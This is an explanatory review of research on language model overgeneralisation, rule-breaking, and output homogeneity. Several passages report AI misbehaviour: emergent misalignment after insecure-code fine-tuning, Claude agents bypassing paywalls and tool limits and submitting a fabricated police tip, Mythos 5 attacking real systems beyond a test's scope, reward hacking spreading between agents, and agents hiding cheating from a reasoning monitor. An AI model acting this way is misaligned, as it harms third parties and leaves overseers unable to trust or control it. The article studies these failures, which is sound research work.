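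"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models made broader claims than the papers did. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases.

The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were also 4.85 times as high for the models as for human summarisers. The difference in how often it happened was smaller. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, for example, this odds ratio would put the models at about 55%, less than three times the human rate. All the models are now old, so the figures do not give a current rate.

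The cause is less clear than with the riddles. Popular science writing is full of general statements, and the people who rate answers in training may prefer a clear conclusion to a heavily qualified one. Either could produce these summaries, and the study does not distinguish between these causes.

### From insecure code to general malice

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

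In a control experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's behaviour towards the user. When the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the model partly learned the broader pattern.

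In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training favours the broader pattern. They trained a model to give harmful advice on one subject only, but had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without this penalty, the model became generally misaligned. General misalignment fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model's weights.

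### One label, several mechanisms

In every case of overgeneralisation, a model extends a pattern that fits many examples to one it doesn't fit, but the causes differ. A memorised answer can mislead a model about a riddle, but likely answers also affect its output on sentences it has probably never seen. In the car wash example, the model gives too much weight to a real consideration. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning has changed the model, so it can overgeneralise even when nothing in the prompt is misleading.

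Even similar errors can have different causes. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) examined two open models that failed in opposite ways on questions with hidden requirements and found different internal mechanisms behind the failures.

These results give some support to the idea that models imitate without understanding, because many of the errors follow patterns in the training text. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes the middle position that models extrapolate from such patterns in directions the prompt suggests. It notes that models are worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, but still do better than chance. Simple imitation also doesn't easily explain emergent misalignment, since whether training on the same insecure code made a model malicious depended on why the user had asked for the code.

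## Why do models break rules they have been given?

The car wash question never states that the car has to be there, so a model must infer the requirement. Models also break rules that the user has stated explicitly. Sometimes the forbidden word is by far the most likely answer, and sometimes the prompt contains more rules than the model can follow at once. In other cases, the model breaks a rule because it can't finish its task otherwise.

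### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

*Semantic Gravity Wells* reports how a word's probability affects whether a model obeys a ban on it. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "The capital of France is" (Paris) or "Spill the" (beans). The researcher first measured P₀, the probability that the model would answer with the word without a ban, then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

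| Probability of the word without the rule (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

A curve fitted to these answers gives

chance of breaking the rule = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a word the model would never have used, P₀ is 0 and the chance that it breaks the rule is σ(−2.95), or about 5%. For a word it was certain to use, P₀ is 1 and the chance is σ(−0.19), or about 45%, so it still obeys slightly more often than not. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts with the same P₀ differ widely.

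To see why, the researcher compared prompts where the model's most likely answer kept the rule with prompts where it broke the rule. Where P₀ was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 on prompts where that answer kept the rule and 0.19 on prompts where it didn't. Part of this gap exists by definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays probable.

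In the first 22 of the model's 28 layers, the forbidden word has almost no probability, with or without the rule. In the last six, the feed-forward parts, which process each token's representation separately, raise the word's score. By the final layers, the attention parts, which bring in information from the rest of the prompt, lower it. For words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the feed-forward part of the last layer added 12.4 to the score when the model broke the rule and 9.7 when it kept it. Attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. Together, these differences make the score about 3.1 higher when the model broke the rule, which would multiply the word's odds by more than 20 if the other scores stayed the same.

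The researcher also copied activity from a run without the rule into a run with it. When the model had followed the rule, copying the output of any layer up to the third-last raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, because the remaining layers could still get the rule from elsewhere in the prompt and apply it. Copying the output of the second-last layer raised it by 0.24. In this model, much of the suppression can therefore happen in the last two layers, which leaves little room for correction if they fail.

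A popular explanation is that naming a forbidden word makes the model more likely to use it, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. This accounts for some failures. The instruction made the word more probable in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes, and did so most often for words that were improbable to begin with. The model also gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it did the same in 93% of successes, so this pattern is not evidence for the explanation. A broader ban, such as "do not mention any cities", might avoid naming the word, but the experiments did not test this.

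These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researcher reran every experiment after finding errors in the first. They still cover only one small model giving one-word answers. Larger models writing longer texts seem to follow such bans easily. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models and found that they avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when this was the only rule, and 87% of the time when there were at least seven others. The two results are compatible because an essay usually offers many ways to avoid a word, while "The capital of France is" has only one natural ending.

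### When there are too many rules

Vasileva's benchmark tests how well models follow rules as the number of rules grows. Each prompt combines one to twelve of 36 kinds of rule. One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy in three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software discards combinations of rules that contradict each other and checks every rule, so no model has to act as judge.

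With k rules in the prompt, the average share of individual rules that the models kept was close to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

For eight rules this gives 41%. But a user who sets eight rules wants all eight followed, and the models did this in only 5.7% of cases. GPT-5.5 did best, keeping every rule at least half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the 15 models had already fallen below half with three rules.

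Rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, lost reliability twice as fast as rules about particular words. Vasileva's explanation is that a model can satisfy some rules with a single decision, such as including a required word, but must track others through the whole text. A model that writes 48 words when told to write exactly 50 has evidently interpreted the rule correctly but failed to meet it.

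### Do the rules fail independently?

Vasileva argues that failures are "nearly independent", meaning that breaking one rule barely changes the chance that a model will break another, but the results suggest otherwise. If failures were nearly independent, models that kept each of eight rules 41% of the time would keep all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). The models kept all eight about 70 times as often.

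Averaging over very different models explains part of the gap. Suppose one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another keeps each rule 2% of the time. Their average is 41%, but the first model would keep all eight rules 17% of the time, so the average chance of a perfect answer is about 8%. The real models also differ greatly. With eight rules, GPT-5.5 kept 80.2% of them and Kimi K2.6 kept 14.7%. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives a fairer prediction:

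| Method | Chance of keeping all eight rules |
|---|---|
| Average rate of all models, to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model's rate to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Differences between the rules cannot easily explain the rest. Some sets of eight rules are easier to follow than others, but if the rules were chosen at random and failures were independent, the easy and hard sets would roughly cancel out. The software rejected about 82% of the eight-rule combinations as contradictory, so the sets are not completely random and the mix of rules may still contribute.

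Vasileva makes a similar comparison using each rule's own pass rate and finds that actual success with eight rules is about 4 points above the prediction. However, the comparison is flawed, because it also finds an excess of 26 points for prompts with only one rule, where there are no other rules to depend on. This is probably because the pass rates are averaged over prompts with one to twelve rules, which makes them too low for a prompt with one.

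Answers that fail as a whole better explain the remaining gap. The models had to put their answer between two markers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When it left them out, the software checked its working notes along with the answer, and many rules failed together. When it produced a clean answer, it tended to keep all the rules. If every rule that Gemini kept at k = 8 had been part of a perfect answer, Gemini alone would have added 2 points to the average. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused about half of the possible tasks they failed, and a refusal breaks most rules at once.

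Vasileva's measure of dependence misses these cases because it takes the median correlation across models for each pair of rules, so a few unusual models hardly affect it. These medians average only 0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet even GPT-5.5 departs from independence. When given six rules, it kept each one 85.8% of the time. If it broke each rule independently, it would keep all six in 40% of its answers, but it did so in at least 50%.

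Failures do therefore accumulate, but they are less independent than Vasileva suggests. Vasileva concludes that only greater reliability on individual rules will help, but a model whose whole answers fail because of formatting mistakes or needless refusals could improve by avoiding these, without getting better at any particular rule.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its own answer raised the share of perfect answers by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on Claude 4.7 Opus.

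Allowing five attempts instead of one helped more, with gains of up to 22–24 points when a prompt counted as a success if any attempt was perfect. If the attempts had been independent, the gains would have been 51–54 points. For example, a model with a 20% chance of success on each try should succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time. The actual gains were smaller because the models tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly. Retrying also requires an external checker to pick out the good answer.

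Short output limits may explain some of the collapse. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it finishes. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at three rules in the main test, but not until five rules with a higher limit. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went up to 16,384 tokens. The benchmark predates models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it does not show how many rules the best current models can keep.

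Rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and described each successful answer in five rules, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same problems with these rules, which its earlier answers had already followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, still solved 91.4% of the problems, averaged over maths, general knowledge and coding. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of its coding problems the second time.

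Some of this loss has nothing to do with rules, since a model that solved a hard problem once may fail the next time. As a check, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to the same length as the versions with rules, but without adding any rules. Six models solved 93–98% of the reworded problems and 87–91% of those with rules. The rules themselves therefore lowered scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, and rewording or chance accounts for the rest of the loss.

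The first few rules caused most of the drop in performance, and adding more made little further difference. The models also attended more to the rules in failed attempts than in successful ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rules may draw attention away from the problem, but difficulty with the problem might also cause the models to attend more to the rules.

### When instructions conflict

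Some prompts contain rules that conflict, so a model has to break one of them. Vasileva's tests included 444 such prompts. When a prompt banned a letter and required a word containing it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never kept the ban. But when a prompt banned digits and required certain numbers to be written as digits, they kept the ban 91% of the time and never supplied the numbers. The models therefore have no general preference for bans over requirements, or the reverse.

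In both cases the models kept the rule that is easier for them. Across the ordinary prompts, they included required words 80% of the time but avoided a forbidden letter only 51% of the time. They avoided digits 83% of the time but produced the right set of numbers only 34% of the time. However, they also broke the letter ban to list items in a logical order, which is usually harder for them, so ease does not explain every choice.

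Conflicts matter more when the instructions come from different people. For example, a customer may ask for something that a company has forbidden in the system prompt. Developers usually train models to follow an order of priority, called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and both outrank any text the model finds in a document or on a web page. Ranking such text last is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in it.

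A model that ranks the system prompt above the user's instructions may look disobedient to the user. If the company's system prompt limits answers to 100 words and the user asks for 500, the model has to break the user's rule to follow the company's. Users usually can't see the system prompt, so they may not be able to tell this from an ordinary failure. The model has learned this ranking but isn't strictly bound by it, so it can still follow a lower-ranking instruction over a higher one.

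Vasileva's impossible prompts don't test this order, because the conflicting rules all came in the same request. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) comes closer to ordinary business use. It gave 13 models 600 customer queries each, along with a company's rules on tone, format, scope and procedure. GPT-5 broke the rules least often, 660 times, or about 1.1 times per answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke them 1,330 times, or about 2.2 times per answer. Turning on extended reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced its total only from 1,202 to 1,094.

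These numbers are rough. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested, all of which are now old. The study also counted how often models broke the company's rules, but didn't test those rules against conflicting user requests. It shows that models often fail to follow the system prompt even when nobody asks them to ignore it, but not how reliably they follow it when a user asks for something that conflicts with it.

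### When breaking the rule gets the job done

A rule can also conflict with the task. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, may be unable to finish without breaking a rule. It could stop and report the problem, but that would leave the task unfinished.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. In some, Claude bypassed a website's restrictions to get data that required payment or an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-reading tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it does not say how many times Claude met a similar obstacle and stopped.

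The best-known case in the report is less clearly a broken rule. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and Claude submitted a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms in general. Any sensible reading of the instructions would still have excluded what Claude did. The tip was also a fabrication, mentioning someone "matching the description" although the page contained no description.

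More serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so this rate doesn't show how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use.

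Anthropic had a similar problem in its own testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, did not hide what they had done and in some cases tried to stop. But when its researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely, so mistaking reality for a simulation cannot be the whole explanation. The models seem to have given too much weight to the assigned task, and this account shows no sign that they were pursuing a different goal.

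An agent that gets around a paywall fails in a different way from a model that writes 48 words instead of 50. The model gains nothing from its error and would have kept the rule if it could count better. The agent could have kept its rule by doing nothing. Greater skill may make this kind of failure worse, because a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle.

Vasileva found that 82% of the answers that passed a rule requiring code blocks contained empty ones. The models had satisfied the checking software without doing what the rule was for. This resembles reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

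### How cheating spreads between agents

Controlled experiments can show whether an agent breaks a rule depending on what it stands to gain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass that test.

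Of the agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. In these teams, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. The rule and the model's weights were the same throughout.

The accepted cheat might work as permission, by showing that the rule doesn't really apply, or as a method, by showing how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both:

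- **Permission.** Some agents working alone saw no cheat, only a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. This raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. In another experiment, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- **Method.** Showing agents a working cheat with no author and no label raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Many agents also copied cheats that had failed. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

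One sentence about how the work would be accepted should not affect an agent's ability to understand or keep the rule. Its large effect suggests that these agents could comply, but that the prospect of acceptance outweighed the ban. This is the clearest evidence that reward hacking has a different cause from forgetting a rule or losing count.

Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Over the next three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents about the faulty test held the share to 12%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

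The habit of cheating depended heavily on what was in the agent's context. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The agents had not permanently learned to cheat, because their weights never changed.

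Models differed greatly. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when they could see a cheat that had been accepted, they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found the opposite ranking of developers, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's record in one test may not carry over to another. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results do not show how often cheating would begin in a working team of agents.

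The experiments also do not show where the willingness to cheat comes from. Training is a plausible source, because reinforcement learning often rewards code for passing tests even when it uses a forbidden shortcut. Vaid cites several studies in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. Penalising reward hacking can also make it harder to detect. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, agents were penalised during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, they kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

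## Why is so much model writing alike?

Text can follow every rule in the prompt, contain nothing false and still be generic. A single model can give nearly the same answer each time it receives a prompt. According to a forum post, *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Different models can also converge on the same answer. A model that repeats itself doesn't always match the others, because its usual answer may be one they rarely give. Both kinds of similarity can occur without a memorised passage.

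### Measuring variety

One way to measure variety is to sort answers by their main idea and count them. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, and eight compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. The model has used three ideas, but two of them hardly matter. The effective number of ideas takes this into account:

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. The part in brackets, called the entropy, is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The ten metaphors are about as varied as ten split evenly between two ideas. Three equally common ideas would give a score of 3. If the ten metaphors came from ten different models, the same formula would measure convergence between models.

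Sorting by idea takes judgement, so many researchers use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The Vendi score uses these similarities to calculate an effective number of texts, so two texts with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4. Embeddings also respond to features other than ideas, such as text length (*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, 2026).

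### Metaphors about time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known evidence of convergence, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave each one 50 times to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a plot of the answers showed a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

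*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which average between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the unrelated pairs are only a reference for the scale.

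Describing the metaphors for time as two groups was misleading. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used a wide range of rare metaphors. This correction hardly makes the models look more original. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody had asked people for the same metaphors. People might compare time to a river just as often as models do, since the image is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

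### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses no embeddings and includes a human comparison. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

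For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of the same categories around 2004, counting only each student's first answer. The most common answer took an average of 69% among models and 36% among students. Some individual answers show how the two groups differ:

| Answer | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
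| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor, as an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| United States, as a country | 0.2% | 66% |

In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, counting one answer per model, and 8.9 for students. Models were more varied than students only for countries, where most students named their own, and very slightly for occupations. The comparison is imperfect because only the students knew they were writing a list. But a broader group of people would probably have given even more varied answers.

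Models do not simply choose the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", but models chose it for only 4 of 828 vegetables. If they had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%.

Parikh's census also measures convergence separately from repetition. It scores an answer by its surprisal, which is roughly −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match it. An answer that half of them give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth give scores 3. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most conventional answers, averaging 1.00 bits, and Phi-4 had the least conventional, at 5.30. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, which is repetitive but unusual. Asking for something unusual doesn't necessarily prevent convergence. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual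 fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Models' essays and stories may be more or less alike than their one-word answers. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes research in which collections of model-written texts added new content more slowly than collections of human-written ones, even when researchers changed the prompts or settings to encourage variety. The claim that models' outputs converge is well supported, but how much they converge beyond one-word answers is uncertain.

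### Which stage of training narrows the output?

A model that imitated its training text perfectly would produce writing as varied as that text. Base models come closest to this, and their writing is more varied than that of assistants, so imitation alone does not explain why so much model writing is alike.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this loss through Olmo 3, an open family whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage. Three lines start from the same base model, with 7 billion parameters. The Think line learns to reason before answering, the Instruct line answers directly, and the RL-Zero line goes straight to reinforcement learning on scored tasks. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each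 stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Line | Training on examples | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early drop in the Think line to its training examples, because only two other models wrote the answers. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after this stage and trains on examples from more sources, which restored some of the variety. Preference training then removed much of it again. This suggests the choice of data matters as much as the type of training, but the two lines differ in several ways and no experiment changed the data alone. Switching off reasoning in the Think models did not bring the variety back.

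Some of the lost variety is no loss to the user. If half of a base model's answers to a maths problem are wrong, the wrong ones make its output more varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers:

| Task | Removal of wrong answers | Narrowing among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 17% | 83% |
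| Mathematics (three sets) | 36–43% | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 62% | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | over 90% | under 10% |

On school maths problems, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and these had an effective number of 1.7. The Think and Instruct models got about 15 right, with an effective number of 1.3 to 1.6. The base model's right answers were already not very varied. The low figure for HumanEval also depends on the measure, because the Think model's correct programs were very similar in structure.

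Stories have no wrong answers to remove, yet the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both finished assistants. The model that judged the stories still preferred the assistants' to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think model's stories used more varied words and phrases than the base model's, even though their content was more alike.

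Narrowing can also lead to more false answers. On questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the model's single most likely answer. A user who asks several times and gets the same reply may take this as confirmation when the model is only repeating the misconception.

### Were the favourites there from the start?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training reveals preferences that the base model already has. When they gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the completions varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. The weights had not changed, so the base models must already have contained these preferences. The most common metaphor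 was not the same in all three models, so strong repetition within each model does not guarantee convergence between them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand general examples. Adding one metaphor that used the model's favourite image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect. Fortier and colleagues conclude that training on examples can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because the model learned the odd image when they repeated the example five to seven times.

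Later training can also add favourites. Parikh asked the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B about 200 times to pick a word, and it never chose "serendipity". After training on examples, the model chose it more often than any other word, 14% of the time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the stock "Elias/lighthouse" story pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

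Parikh's results for the other categories help to reconcile the two views. For each category, he compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers. The most popular answer already had the highest probability in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training on examples did not raise this share, but in Olmo 3.1 32B it increased the most popular answer's probability relative to the others. Many of the favourite answers therefore come from pretraining, while post-training makes the model choose them much more often.

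Results for models of different sizes support this division. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen and Llama models continue "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, the larger models' stories were less varied than the smaller models'. In models the researchers trained themselves, variety also fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose. The researchers suggest that larger models fit the narrow set of fine-tuning examples more closely.

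Researchers still disagree about which training stage narrows model writing the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that found almost all of the narrowing happened during preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage responsible differs between model families, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

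### How rewards favour typical answers

Preference training can narrow a model's output even if the answers it favours are no better than the rest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give a higher score for helpfulness to the answer that a base model considered more likely. Zhang and colleagues express this as

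r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, r_true(y) is its real quality, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model. The bias α would be zero if raters did not care how typical the text was. Estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. More probable text may also be clearer or better organised, so some of this preference could reflect quality that the correctness scores missed.

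Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the simplest analysis, the starting model is the base model and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

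where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a small difference in reward can therefore become an enormous difference in probability. Suppose the base model has only two metaphors for time, the river with a probability of 60% and the thief with 40%:

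| Rewards | River | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, with any β | 60% | 40% |
| River 0.1 higher, β = 1 | 62% | 38% |
| River 0.1 higher, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| River 0.1 higher, β = 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The last row has the same difference in reward as the two rows above it, but its penalty is too weak to preserve the thief metaphor. Even when the rewards are equal, the model still uses one metaphor more often, because the base model did.

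Typicality bias creates a difference in reward where there is none in quality. If both metaphors are equally good, putting the biased reward into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is four times β, γ is 5. The original odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the river become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the river's share rises from 60% to 88%. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it is built into the weights.

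*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, since no answer's probability reaches zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but at 0.003%, a user would have to ask for about 33,000 metaphors to expect one thief. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

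The formula describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, which might be expected to cause the most extreme narrowing. One reason may be that all correct answers to a maths problem earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model towards any one of them. Training also seems to have stopped well short of the optimum, since the RL-Zero models solved only 50–61% of the school maths problems.

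### When models learn from models

Different companies' models may give similar answers because they are trained on similar web text and on ratings from similar people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or text written by other models may also contribute, but they could not test this because the companies keep their training data private.

Olmo 3 shows how training on other models' answers can spread a model's habits. Its Think line was trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its Instruct line on answers from several GPT models. In Parikh's census, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from general habits alone. Shared training is a plausible reason, although the census does not identify which part of the training is responsible.

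If each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output, rare ideas can disappear by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's stories are set in a desert. A sample of 100 stories will contain no desert stories 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A new model trained only on such a sample would be unlikely to write about deserts, and the next generation would be even less likely to. This process is called model collapse. *Mode* collapse, the narrowing of one model's output, can happen without it.

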